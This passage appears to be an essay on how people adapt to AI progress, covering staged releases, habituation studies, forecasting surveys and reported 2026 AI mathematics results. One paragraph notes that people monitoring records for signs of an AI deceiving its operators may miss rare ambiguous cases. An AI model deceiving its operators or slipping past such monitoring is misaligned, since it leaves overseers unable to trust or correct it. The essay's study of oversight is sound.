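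OpenAI first tried a staged release in 2019 with GPT-2, a language model that could continue a piece of text for several fairly coherent paragraphs. In February it announced the model but withheld the full version, fearing that people would use it to write misleading news, impersonate others and mass-produce spam. It released a much smaller version at once, larger ones in May and August, and the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

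GPT-2 seems to support the case for calm, since a system that had seemed too dangerous to publish seemed harmless enough nine months later. But the episode is hard to interpret. The fear may have been exaggerated from the start, the delay may have helped, or the model may have been too weak to be worth misusing. Nobody released an identical model all at once for comparison, and a lack of strong evidence of misuse doesn't show that nobody misused it.

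The episode did harm whichever explanation is right, because a warning that is not followed by any danger makes the next one less credible. Suppose a listener thinks there is an 80 percent chance that a company is careful with its warnings and a 20 percent chance that it exaggerates, and that 5 percent of new models are dangerous. Either kind of company would warn about 90 percent of the dangerous models. A careful company would also warn about 2 percent of the harmless ones, and an exaggerating company about half of them.

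When the company issues its first warning, the listener should think there is a 29 percent chance that the model is dangerous. If the model turns out to be harmless, the listener's confidence that the company is careful falls from 80 percent to about 14 percent. The company's next warning then raises the listener's estimate of the chance of danger to only about 10 percent. The listener has reasoned correctly at each step, but the next model may still be far more dangerous than the last.

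The loss is so large because the listener expected a careful company to be right most of the time. If the company had said there was a 1 in 20 chance of serious misuse, an uneventful year would be roughly what it had predicted and would hardly damage its reputation. OpenAI did say in 2019 that it wasn't sure it had made the right decision, but it gave no number, and headlines about an AI "too dangerous to release" conveyed little of that uncertainty. In a 2024 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor called estimates of the chance that AI will wipe out humanity too unreliable to inform policy. Estimates of the chance that people will misuse a particular model should be easier to check, because companies release many models and can count cases of misuse.

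### Losing awe and gaining knowledge

A further argument for calm is that people who know less about AI tend to be more in awe of it. In *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity* (2025), the marketing researchers Tully, Longoni and Appel compared how much people knew about AI with how willing they were to use it. Most of their seven studies measured knowledge with a multiple-choice test of 17 or 25 questions. Most people they polled beforehand expected those who knew more about AI to be keener on it, and all 36 executives they asked at a large European insurance company said they would aim AI products at customers who knew more.

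In two studies, people who knew less about AI were more open to using it. Among 234 undergraduates, those who scored lower on a test of AI knowledge were more willing to let a chatbot do their writing assignments. In a representative sample of 1,006 Americans, people who knew less were more likely to prefer AI to a human for tasks such as making up a funny story, and to say that AI seemed magical. The researchers' explanation is that these tasks appear to need human qualities. Someone who knows little about AI may think a program needs a sense of humor to judge a joke, and find that amazing, while someone who knows more will see that it can do so by matching patterns.

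They tested this by assigning another 1,006 people to one of two sets of tasks, based on Santoro and Monin's lists of human attributes. One set had tasks that seem to need distinctly human qualities, such as writing an opinion piece, and the other had tasks that don't, such as checking facts for a news outlet. People who knew less were again more receptive to AI for the first set, but they were less receptive than people who knew more for the second.

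The most useful study for this question asked 1,000 people about awe, fear and capability separately. The table shows average differences, calculated from the paper's coefficients, between people whose test scores were five questions apart. The differences are on seven-point scales.

| Measure | Difference for people with five more correct answers out of 17 |
|---|---|
| Feelings of awe | −0.70 |
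| AI seems magical | −0.65 |
| Fear of AI's effect on humanity | −0.45 |
| Willingness to adopt AI | −0.20 |
| Rating of what AI can do | +0.35 |

People who knew more about AI felt less awe but thought it was more capable. This supports the view that a person can stop marvelling at AI without underestimating it. Weizenbaum, by contrast, expected ELIZA's users to think less of the program once they understood it.

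Tully and colleagues measured what people already knew about AI instead of teaching them, so their study can't show that learning about AI makes awe fade. The differences between more and less knowledgeable people were also modest. Knowledgeable people were less afraid, but the study doesn't show whether they judged the danger better or were complacent about it.

Another of the studies gives some reason to doubt that familiarity brings understanding. Tully and colleagues asked 401 people how often they had used various AI tools in the past six months, and those who had used them more often scored lower on the test. So the people most used to AI may not be the ones who have lost their awe by learning how it works.

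### Being calm and being prepared

Even people who understand today's AI well may know little about the next system. At a workshop in July 2025, Kapoor and a co-writer of *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates AI research and then improves very rapidly, looked for strong disagreements about the near future and found none. In their joint essay in the magazine Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025), both sides say they expect AI to be a normal technology until "strong AGI" arrives. By this they mean systems that can learn, adapt, work on their own and cooperate at least as well as the best humans, and do nearly everything faster and more cheaply.

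If both sides predicted a few ordinary years with AI, the fact that life has been ordinary so far is little reason for comfort. Those years are about equally likely on either view, so they are hardly evidence for either. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply from the *AI 2027* side, puts the start of rapid self-improvement within two to ten years. A person who has used chatbots happily since 2022 hasn't observed anything that rules this out.

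The argument from slow adoption is also weaker for misuse than for jobs. Narayanan and Kapoor (2026), in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, concede that attackers don't have to wait for organisations to reform. They were answering the journalist Derek Thompson, who accepts their account of the labour market but thinks AI's risks are abnormal enough to justify government limits on what companies release. They say schools, hospitals and power grids will be at real risk from AI-assisted hacking, and that the transition won't be smooth by default.

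Narayanan and Kapoor's answer is resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. When computer worms first spread across the internet, companies paid people to report flaws, tested software automatically and got better at patching it, while governments left access to computers unrestricted. Programs that find flaws far faster than any person have been free for years, and defenders have come to rely on them. Restricting AI models, they argue, would gain a few months at most, because models that anyone can download are only months behind the best ones.

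Their history is encouraging, but they chose technologies that society has already survived. Even in those cases calm alone wasn't enough, because somebody had to do the patching. They themselves say governments have done too little of the equivalent work for AI. In May 2026 they wrote that the United States had still taken no concrete federal action even on measures that both sides support, such as independent audits and protection for safety researchers.

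Releasing AI in small steps helps only if people use the time between steps to prepare. But small steps can make preparation seem less urgent, because each one resets what people expect.

### What would show that AI isn't normal

In the joint essay, Narayanan and Kapoor agree that if someone develops and deploys strong AGI within a decade, their view "has failed and/or is no longer useful". They have also written that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, meaning it builds better versions of itself.

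Deployed strong AGI would be a clear test, but the danger may have arrived by then. Recursive self-improvement would come earlier but is harder to recognise. In the 2026 keynote, Narayanan said that the term could describe a system that tries thousands of small changes and keeps the ones that work, which he called "glorified hyperparameter search". It could also describe a system that replaces the creativity of the hundreds of thousands of researchers whose work goes into AI. If a company announced recursive self-improvement, people would first argue about which of these it had built.

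They have responded to the events of 2026 by conceding some points while keeping their main claim. In May, Google said that a team of AI agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for about $900. In their newsletter *AI as Normal Technology*, Kapoor, Narayanan and three colleagues pointed out that the prompt ran to thousands of lines, that student projects of this kind are widely available online, and that Google had released neither the code nor the logs. But they accepted that the experiment added to growing evidence that agents can work for very long periods with little or no help.

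The joint essay also said that AI might match or beat expert humans on nearly every existing test by 2027 or 2028, possibly including ARC-AGI-3. Narayanan and Kapoor said that this wouldn't mean AI could do the corresponding jobs. Because they said so before this year's benchmark results, including GPT-6.2 Astra's perfect score, nobody can fairly accuse them of moving the goalposts.

Another forecast has fared worse. Both sides expected that AI would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029. In 2026 OpenAI published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, which included solutions to two problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. AI generated the mathematical arguments, and OpenAI's staff helped write them up and put them in a form that a computer could check. If mathematics counts as science, the forecast proved wrong more than two years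 early.

Narayanan's keynote contains a possible defence. He thinks AI is much better at tasks where the answer can be verified, and few things are easier to verify than a proof. He also allowed for exceptions "in narrow domains like Erdos problems" but insisted that AI is nowhere near making the great surprising connections of human science. This is consistent with what he had said before, but *AI 2027* made the same failed forecast, and it already expected faster progress than he did. A result that came sooner than both sides expected should move everyone towards the faster view.

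Narayanan and Kapoor are also running a test that could count against their view. They give AI agents a few thousand dollars and a machine learning problem that human researchers have already spent months on but haven't published, so the agents can't look up the answer and the researchers can judge the results. The problems are open-ended, so that the agents need judgement and creativity as well as technical skill. In August 2026 Narayanan and Kapoor reported, based on two case studies, that agents can't yet do open-ended AI research. If agents later succeed at problems like these, Narayanan and Kapoor will find it hard to dismiss this as a narrow or easily checked skill.

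## How fast people's sense of normal changes

How much a series of small AI releases dulls people's sense of urgency depends partly on how quickly their expectations adjust to each one. Researchers have measured this carefully for weather and have run experiments on coloured dots and on people's memories of their own forecasts. They have measured it much less for AI, so most of the evidence comes from other subjects, and some of it applies poorly to AI.

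### Weather that stops being news

*Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception* (Moore, Obradovich and colleagues, 2019) used Twitter to study how long people find unusual temperatures remarkable. The researchers collected 2.18 billion tweets that people in the continental United States posted between March 2014 and November 2016, and counted how many mentioned the weather in each county and week. They compared these counts with each county's temperatures over the previous 15 years. Because some counties had warmed or cooled more than others at particular times of year, the researchers could check whether people tweeted less about an unusually warm or cold week in counties that had recently had several like it.

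People tweeted about the weather more than usual when a cold week was 3°C colder than their county's average for the 1980s. They no longer did so if the same week had been equally cold for more than five years in a row. People seemed to judge the weather against what they had experienced two to eight years earlier, with the period two to four years back counting most. Hot, humid weeks became unremarkable even sooner, although that estimate is less precise.

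People might have stopped commenting because they had learned to cope, for instance by buying warmer coats. To check this, the researchers measured the mood of tweets that didn't mention the weather. Extreme cold and humid heat still made those tweets more negative after five to ten years of exposure, even though people had stopped commenting on the weather.

So people who stop talking about AI have not necessarily adjusted to it. They could stop talking about AI-written scams, for example, without getting any better at preventing them.

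The speed at which people's sense of normal weather changes is harder to apply to AI. A county can have the same cold week six years in a row, but AI companies replace their systems every few months, so nobody gets six years to get used to one level of ability. If people judged AI against what it could do two to eight years ago, they would compare a 2026 model with the systems of 2018 to 2024 and be astonished every day, which most people plainly aren't. Moore and colleagues also studied only average temperatures, and they suspect that people find it harder to get used to storms, floods and wildfires. An AI accident that hurt people might likewise stay shocking for longer than a chatbot's new skill.

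The researchers also made one rough attempt to test whether the moving standard is linked to opinion. The share of people in a county who believed in climate change was related to how unusual its recent temperatures were by that standard, even after accounting for how much the county had warmed since the 1980s. The researchers call this an initial result. If it holds up, a moving standard affects what people believe about a danger as well as what they talk about.

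### Why steady progress feels small

Moore and colleagues also applied such a standard to 40 simulations of the American climate up to 2100 under high emissions. The warming is very large compared with the average for 1981 to 2010. But by the standard that people seem to use, a typical year is only slightly warmer than normal, and about a quarter of years feel cooler than normal.

A simple model shows how a large change can nearly vanish like this. Call the actual level of AI capability C, and call a person's reference point R, meaning the level of performance they currently expect. In each period the person moves their reference point part of the way towards what they have just seen:

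R(t+1) = R(t) + γ(C(t) − R(t)).

Here γ is a number between 0 and 1 that gives the speed of adjustment. The person feels the gap, C − R. Suppose γ is 0.5, so people close half the gap in every period. Suppose also that capability rises by 8 in total, either in one jump or in eight steps of 1.

| Period | Gap felt after one jump of 8 | Gap felt during eight steps of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 1 |
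| 2 | 4 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 2 | 1.75 |
| 4 | 1 | 1.88 |
| 8 | 0.06 | 1.99 |

After eight periods, capability is the same in both cases. The person who saw the jump felt an advance of 8 at its height, while the person who saw the steps never felt more than 2. The felt advance stops growing at 2 because halving it then removes as much as the next step adds. In general, the limit is the step size divided by γ.

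The change people feel equals the speed of change multiplied by the average age of whatever they compare the present with. For example, if a place warms by 0.05°C a year and people compare each year's weather with that of four years earlier, on average, they will feel a warming of 0.2°C, however many decades the warming continues.

In the model, both people feel the same total gap of 16 over all periods, including those after capability stops rising. Small steps spread the feeling out without reducing it, so gradual progress hides danger only if people need a strong feeling before they act. If someone writes to their representative only when the gap reaches 3, the jump will prompt them in two periods and the steps never will. Such a threshold is plausible, because a mild worry is easier to suppress in company, as the students in the smoke-filled room may have done, but it isn't part of the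 equation.

The model also implies that people notice acceleration. If the steps grow from 1 to 3, the ceiling rises from 2 to 6. But people can't feel the level that progress has reached, and a system could become dangerous at a steady pace.

Ganuthula, Balaraman and Vohra (2025), in *Hedonic Adaptation in the Age of AI*, apply this model to AI and give each user their own reference point and speed of adjustment. They add that satisfaction should rise with the logarithm of capability, so that each doubling pleases people about as much as the one before. They predict that early adopters will lose their enthusiasm fastest, and that a dramatic release will revive it for a short time. These are sensible guesses, but the paper has no data of its own, its graphs are hypothetical, and it calls the model heuristic.

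OpenAI's GPT-5 would make a good test. It came out in August 2025 after a run of intermediate models, so by this arithmetic it should have felt like a smaller advance than the full improvement since GPT-4. Users' disappointment wouldn't be enough to confirm that, because the advance might have been small. A fair test would have people compare GPT-5 with both GPT-4 and its immediate predecessor without knowing which was which.

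### Lakes that stop freezing

People can also react quite differently to the same trend depending on how it is shown. Liu, Snell and colleagues, in *Binary climate data heightens perceived impact of climate change*, told 799 Americans about a fictional town with cold winters and a lake for skating. Some saw a graph of the town's average winter temperature from 1939 to 2019, and others saw a graph of whether the lake had frozen each winter. The researchers paired the graphs so that the trend was equally strong in both.

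On a scale from 1 to 10, people who saw the lake graph rated the effect of climate change on the town at 7.5 on average, against 6.6 for people who saw the temperatures. They also thought the temperature had risen more, although their graph didn't show any temperatures. The published version, *Binary climate data visuals amplify perceived impact of climate change* (2025), reports a difference in perceived impact of 0.40 standard deviations, which is moderate. A random person from the lake group would give a higher rating than a random person from the temperature group about 61 percent of the time. The result also held when the researchers used records from five real lakes.

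The researchers think yes-or-no data create an illusion of sudden change. In a second experiment, 73 percent of people who saw a lake graph thought it contained a sudden shift, compared with 56 percent of those who saw a temperature graph. The researchers had generated both graphs with a constant rate of change, so neither contained a sudden shift.

A statistical program that looked for the most probable breaking point tended to reproduce the same illusion. Temperatures vary a lot from year to year, so a few warm winters could fit within ordinary variation. A record of "froze" and "did not freeze" has no separate amount of variation that could account for a drift, so the program tended to find a particular point at which the odds of freezing changed. When the researchers set the program to treat temperatures as less variable than they really are, it began to find sharper breaks in them as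 well.

AI milestones are a lot like the lake. Go programs had been getting stronger for years, and Yamashita could extrapolate the trend. But the answer to whether a program could beat a top professional was "no" every year until it suddenly became "yes". Part of the shock of 2016 may therefore have come from asking a yes-or-no question, as Brundage more or less argued at the time. People who saw the lake graph were wrong that the change had been sudden but right that it was large, and the same could be true of people alarmed by AlphaGo.

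The lake is an imperfect comparison for AI progress because participants saw eighty winters at once, each marked as frozen or not, while people experience AI progress one release at a time. A machine also beats the world champion for the first time only once. A chart of many tasks, marking the years in which AI could do each one, would be a closer match. Liu and colleagues note that they tested people in a single sitting, and they ask whether people would also get used to a lake that had abruptly stopped freezing. Ten years after AlphaGo, people do seem to get used to such abrupt changes.

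### Blue dots and borderline cases

In the weather study and the model, the level that people expect changes. The boundaries of a category can also move, which is closer to what critics mean by moving the goalposts. In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018) showed people 1,000 dots, one at a time, ranging from very purple to very blue, and asked whether each dot was blue. After 200 dots, the researchers made blue dots rarer for some participants, who then started to call dots blue that they had earlier called not blue.

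The effect was surprisingly hard to prevent. Telling some people beforehand that blue dots would definitely become rarer made no difference. Others still showed the effect after the researchers told them to be consistent, including those who were paid for it. It also appeared with more serious material. When threatening faces became rare, people began to see neutral faces as threatening. When unethical proposals for experiments became rare, people playing the part of an ethics reviewer rejected more of the ambiguous proposals.

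In a reversed version of the experiment, which is the best match for AI, blue dots became more common and people called fewer dots blue. By analogy, if impressive AI results become more common, people should call fewer of the borderline ones impressive, even if they are trying to keep their standard fixed. This explanation is more charitable than Tesler's to the people whom critics accuse of moving the goalposts, because the participants had no pride at stake in what counts as blue. It also suggests that people may not notice their own standards changing.

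The same would apply to warning signs. As AI systems misbehave more often, people would stop counting borderline incidents as alarming, roughly as Alexander described. If developers made serious incidents rare, reviewers might start to treat trivial ones as serious, and it would look as if nothing had improved.

There are reasons for caution here. The first study analysed only 21 people. The effect appears mainly in ambiguous cases, so it gives no reason to think people would overlook an AI that did something unmistakably terrible. And unlike people who see a dot for half a second, people who have used AI for a year have often learned something about it that justifies a new standard.

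Other experiments have found the opposite. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) note that in visual search, where people look for a target among other objects, they usually miss a larger share of the targets when targets are rare. Someone checking thousands of records for signs that an AI is deceiving its operators may likewise be less likely to flag an ambiguous case because such signs are rare. It isn't obvious whether monitoring an AI is more like searching or sorting dots, and the two lead to opposite mistakes.

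### Remembering that you knew

Someone whose standard has moved could still check it against what they used to think, but their memory of that isn't reliable either. For *I Knew It Would Happen* (1974), Fischhoff and Beyth asked Israeli students in early 1972, before President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union, to estimate the probability of 15 possible outcomes of each trip, such as a meeting between Nixon and Mao. Later, without having warned them, the researchers asked the students to recall their own figures and to say which of the events they believed had happened.

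Most students tended to remember giving higher probabilities than they really had to events they believed had happened. This was true of 67 percent of students after two weeks and 84 percent after three to six months. According to the lines Fischhoff and Beyth fitted to the answers, a student who had originally said 50 percent would typically remember about 73 percent if they thought the event had happened, and about 39 percent if they thought it hadn't. These figures are rough, because some of the points used to fit the lines are based on only a few answers.

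As a result, the students remembered being less surprised than they should have been. Their actual forecasts had been fairly good overall but poor for unlikely events. About 10 percent of the events they had given no chance did happen, as far as they knew. Yet they remembered hardly any of the events that happened as having seemed unlikely. Fischhoff and Beyth thought this would stop people from learning, because surprise is how forecasters find out they need to improve.

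This result probably applies to AI better than the other laboratory results do. The students forecast real events in the news and recalled their forecasts months later, and the gap is often months with AI too. Someone who thought in 2014 that a computer wouldn't beat a top Go player for decades may now sincerely remember having half expected it. They would then see no reason to doubt their current opinion of what AI can't do.

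The bias was weaker for events that didn't happen. Only about 57 percent of students remembered having thought such events less likely than they had really said, which is close to the 50 percent expected by chance. People may therefore remember broken promises about AI, like the self-driving cars promised for 2020, more accurately than they remember their doubts about things AI went on to do. That would make AI's record look worse in hindsight than it was. But the students may have remembered the non-events well because the Nixon trips were better known for what they failed to produce.

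### What researchers have measured on AI itself

The oldest direct evidence concerns artificial voices. Listeners rate each voice from 1 to 5, and researchers average the ratings. *Back to the Future* (Le Maguer, King and Harte, 2022) had listeners re-rate leading systems from a 2013 speech synthesis competition alongside four modern ones. The old systems scored a full point lower than they had originally.

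Listeners may have become harder to please within a single test, rather than over nine years of hearing better voices. Cooper and Yamagishi (2023), in *Investigating Range-Equalizing Bias in Mean Opinion Score Ratings of Synthesized Speech*, started with 187 systems that listeners had once rated together. They then had new listeners rate only the best half, the best quarter, and so on down to the best 11. Systems that had done well among the 187 now scored up to 1.28 points lower. Each listener took part in only one of these tests, so the drop came from the other voices in the test and didn't require years of adaptation. Listeners used the low end of the scale for the worst voice they heard but still gave mostly high marks, so they kept some sense of absolute quality.

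Cooper and Yamagishi report that published scores for the speech system Tacotron 2 fell from 4.53 in 2018 to 4.20 in 2020 and 3.01 in 2022. They warn against treating the series as a measurement, because the studies used different listeners and sentences.

The best measurement for AI comes from a study of votes on Chatbot Arena, a public website where people type a question, get answers from two unnamed models, and vote for the better one, a tie, or "both are bad". *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) used only votes on models that hadn't changed, such as dated versions that companies had promised not to change. That left about 1.26 million votes from May 2023 to August 2024.

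For the same pair of unchanged models, the share of "both are bad" votes averaged 17.1 percent over the whole period and rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. It rose for all fourteen pairs that had plenty of votes in both 2023 and 2024, from 15.5 to 23.3 percent overall. Meanwhile, an average model on the site in August 2024 would beat an average one from May 2023 about 78 percent of the time. Yet across all models, people rejected both answers about as often at the end (20.6 percent) as at the start (19.4 percent). People's standards roughly kept pace with the technology over these 15 months, whereas their sense of normal weather takes about five years to adjust.

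The trend hardly changed when Chen and colleagues adjusted for the language, subject and difficulty of the questions, so it probably wasn't caused by people asking harder questions. Even for easy questions in English, it was 1.30 points a month. The same voters became harsher over time, though the site identifies voters by their internet address, so one "voter" may sometimes be a household or an office. People who first voted in 2024 were also harsher than people who first voted in 2023. They had presumably picked up the higher standard elsewhere, much as Pauly's young fisheries scientists assumed that the fish stocks they first saw were normal.

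The voters could still tell good answers from better ones. Among the 2024 votes that picked a winner, the stronger model's share didn't change. The old voices also kept their order when their scores fell. Comparing an old system directly with a new one therefore gives a fairly stable result, even though people's ratings of how good a system is drift over time. Trying a program from 2016 is a better way to judge how far AI has come since then than relying on one's impressions.

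It's less clear whether the voters were making a mistake. Chen and colleagues count a voter as pickier for demanding more of an answer, but also for examining it more closely and noticing more flaws. Someone who has learned to spot an invented quotation has good reason to reject an answer that once impressed them. The votes don't show whether voters got better at noticing flaws or their reference point simply moved.

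Other studies give a more mixed picture. *Tailored to you* (2026) found that people rated a chatbot as more competent and more useful over several sessions of talking to it. They may have been learning how to get good results from it, and perhaps nothing better came along to compare it with. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026) sometimes presented a language model as stronger or weaker than it was. People lowered their opinion of the model if they felt it had fallen short of their expectations and raised it if they felt it had exceeded them. So advertising can also set a reference point, and a company that oversells its next model could leave people disappointed by a real improvement.

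This is thin evidence for such a common claim. Chen and colleagues write that most data on how people judge AI come from a single moment, from systems that kept changing, or from people who knew which system they were using. Their own data end in August 2024, before the first models that reason at length. A vote for "both are bad" shows that someone is dissatisfied with two answers, but not whether AI surprises them less than it did or whether they think it has become less dangerous.

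Limited evidence suggests that people can get used to today's AI without expecting much less of future AI. *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026) reports a three-wave survey that asked people how much AI influenced their work and private lives and how much they expected it to. As they gained experience, the gap between what they expected and what they had seen shrank, but their expectations for the future stayed high in all three waves. Their ratings don't show how worried they were, because influence can be good or bad.

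## Whether forecasts change when milestones fall

People don't remember well what they used to expect of AI, but dated forecasts record those expectations. If someone wrote in 2022 that a result had a 2 percent chance of arriving by 2025, they can't credibly claim later that they half expected it.

Forecasts also help distinguish two reasons a person might be unimpressed by a new milestone. They may have learned from it, in which case the dates they forecast for harder milestones should change too. Or their reference point may have shifted, so that the milestone no longer surprises them but their other forecasts stay the same.

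### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reviews the institute's 2022 tournament on threats to humanity. The 169 participants were either experts on the threats or superforecasters, people with an outstanding record in earlier forecasting contests. By the time of the review, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers, including four about AI. Three of these were about AI performance on benchmarks: MATH, a set of competition problems for school students; MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across academic subjects; and QuALITY, a test of understanding long passages. The fourth was when an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which happened in July 2025. The table gives the probability each group had assigned to what happened.

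| Question | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU score | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY score | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. If the four results were independent, they would be about 65 times as probable under the experts' forecasts as under the superforecasters'. But the same few advances in language models led to all four, so the real ratio is much smaller, though it still favours the experts on this subject.

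Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both overestimated progress on at least one technology, expecting hydrogen made with renewable electricity to be much cheaper by 2024 than it was. The typical forecaster did no better than two simple rules, one assuming that nothing would change and the other extending the current trend. Yamashita's forecast for Go had used the second rule.

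The institute had hoped to use people's accuracy on short-term questions to judge whose long-term views to trust, but it found almost no correlation between that accuracy and their estimates of the risks by 2100. So the results about mathematics tests are a reason to change forecasts of AI's abilities, but they don't show who is right about catastrophe.

Some forecasters learned quickly. In 2021 the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt commissioned forecasts of AI test scores for the following summer. He reported in *AI forecasting one year in* that the results on MATH and MMLU were far above what the forecasters expected. Steinhardt then made new forecasts for June 2023. According to *AI forecasting two years in*, the MATH result fell at the 41st percentile of his forecast and the MMLU result at the 66th, both fairly close to the median. The crowd on Metaculus, a public forecasting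 website, had given similar ranges.

But a commenter on the first of these posts noticed that Metaculus's date for an Olympiad gold medal "did not shift very much" after the surprising MATH result. Forecasters had revised their expectations for MATH but mostly not for the harder Olympiad.

### Asking the same people again

Surveys of AI researchers cover broader questions, and their forecasts change more slowly. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) describes a 2019 survey that recontacted people who had answered an earlier one. Their dates for human-level machine intelligence had hardly changed, although the 2019 respondents expected many individual milestones sooner than researchers had in 2016. This could be a mistake, or the researchers may have decided that the milestones were further from human-level AI than they had thought.

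Between 2016 and 2023, researchers' median forecast for human-level AI moved from 2061 to 2047. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) leaves open whether they were responding to real progress or continuing an old habit of placing such AI 15 to 25 years away. Habit alone can't explain the change, because someone who always gives the same number of years will name a later date each time, and these researchers went from about 45 years away to 24. But 24 years is within the habitual range, so a better test is whether the forecast date starts moving later again.

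Many of these surveys had different respondents, which makes it hard to tell whether people changed their minds between them. To avoid this problem, the Forecasting Research Institute set up a panel that answers questions about AI every month. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Tetlock and Karger, 2025), it has 339 experts from industry, universities and policy organisations. About 60 superforecasters and a sample of the public also take part.

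In the summer of 2025, the panel rated how important AI would be by 2040 on a scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, like credit cards; level 8 is a technology of the century, like electricity; and level 9 is a technology of the millennium, like agriculture. Members answered the question again in April and May 2026, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports how their ratings changed.

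| Group | 2025 | 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

These changes are small and partly cancel out, since 15 percent of participants raised their answer by more than one level and 11 percent lowered it by more than one. The superforecasters changed their answers the most, which fits with their 2022 forecasts having been the furthest off, while the public barely changed theirs.

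A small change in forecasts isn't necessarily too small, because people who already expected fast progress have little to revise when it arrives. A sharper check comes from a question in the same survey, which asked how long a software task AI would be able to complete with 80 percent reliability by the end of 2026, measured by the time the task takes a human expert. The best result when the survey opened on 20 April was 1.5 hours. Experts predicted 3.4 hours and superforecasters 3.5. On 8 May, while people were still answering, the research group METR published a result of 3.1 hours for Anthropic's Mythos, close to both groups' forecasts for the end of the year.

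In that survey, the median date for AGI was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, assuming it arrives this century. Panel members were predicting when most of the panel would agree that AGI exists, which is a different question from when it will exist. The Forecasting Research Institute had to correct its account of an earlier result that blurred a similar distinction, according to comments on its *Introducing LEAP*.

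### Six months of mathematics

The survey closed nine days before a series of major AI milestones began. On 20 May 2026, OpenAI announced that a language model had resolved the Erdős unit distance problem, which asks how many pairs among n points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. According to Understanding AI, this was the first time a language model had settled a fairly famous problem. By mid-June, more than 2,300 people had signed a manifesto on the use of AI in mathematics, and The Washington Post (2026) described mathematicians as arguing for the soul of their profession.

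The next advance concerned the Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859 and which many mathematicians considered the most important open problem in their subject. The hypothesis is that, apart from some well-understood exceptions, all the points where a certain function, the zeta function, equals zero lie on a single line. If it is true, the number of primes up to any given size is always close to a simple estimate.

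Mathematicians had needed more than fifty years to prove that at least 41.6 percent of the Riemann zeta function's nontrivial zeros lie on the critical line. In August an unreleased Anthropic model raised the figure to 67.2 percent, according to ČT24's *AI zkusila vyřešit Riemannovu hypotézu. Výsledek naznačuje, jak může brzy vypadat věda*. The model, a version of Claude, first tried 650 ideas without success. When an Anthropic developer told it to try again, it spent a day and a half directing about 60 copies of itself, two of which came up with the important ideas. The developer mostly offered encouragement. A higher percentage is still some way from a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, because even a result covering 100 percent of the infinitely many zeros can leave exceptions.

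On 8 September, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations for a moving fluid can break down by producing infinite values. It is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each of which carries a million-dollar prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. Only one had been solved before. According to Port, in *Matemaatika kuulsaimaid miljonipreemiaid ei taha mitte keegi*, about 10,000 AI agents worked for 88 hours, and the mathematicians who coordinated them contributed no mathematical ideas. Estimates of the cost start at ten million dollars. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University published closely related results at almost the same time. Some mathematicians complained that OpenAI had relied on earlier human work more than it acknowledged.

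In October OpenAI released 706 significant results at once, which mathematicians now call "The Drop". That month it also proved the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis in which the zeros lie at least a fixed distance from the edge of the region where they could lie.

On 20 November Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis and a generalised version of it after about six weeks of work. André Weil and others had long ago proved a simpler relative of the hypothesis, and Sergei Stepanov later proved that result again by counting how many times over a function equals zero at a point. This count has no obvious counterpart for whole numbers, because it would require something like differentiating a whole number. Alpöge suggested combining two ideas that had worked in a toy version of the problem. Claude then proposed a very long chain of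 transformations to stand in for differentiation, and by Alpöge's account "far outpaced" him towards the end.

Alpöge published the proof as 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each logical step. By the next day, groups of mathematicians had run it through several independent checking programs and confirmed it. They also checked that the code states the real hypothesis and doesn't exploit a loophole in the software (Yates, 2026, *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*). Yates thinks this may be mathematics' "Move 37 moment", a reference to AlphaGo, which people now compare new milestones with.

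A human proof came out within hours of Alpöge's. Alessandro Masullo, an independent mathematician in Rome, had worked without AI for almost twelve years on a draft of more than 900 pages that took an entirely different approach. Masullo said it was far from ready to submit, but Brian Conrad, his former doctoral adviser at Stanford, called it credible and without major gaps. If Conrad is right, the Riemann hypothesis was closer to being solved than almost anyone thought, with or without AI. So part of the surprise in November was about how close the problem was to being solved, and that part shouldn't count as evidence about AI.

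### What forecasters had expected

In August and September 2025, the expert panel estimated the chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem. The median estimate was 10 percent by 2027, 20 percent by 2030 and 60 percent by 2040, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025). For 2030, a quarter of the experts gave at least 50 percent, and another quarter gave 10 percent or less.

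These figures look worse than they are, because the question counts a problem as solved only when the Clay Institute does, which can't happen until two years after publication. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, the superforecaster Dan Mayland explains that he gave 2 percent for 2027 because this rule nearly excluded it, but 40 percent for 2030 and 80 percent for 2040. His 2 percent may well turn out to be a good forecast, even though AI solved two of the problems within about a year of the survey.

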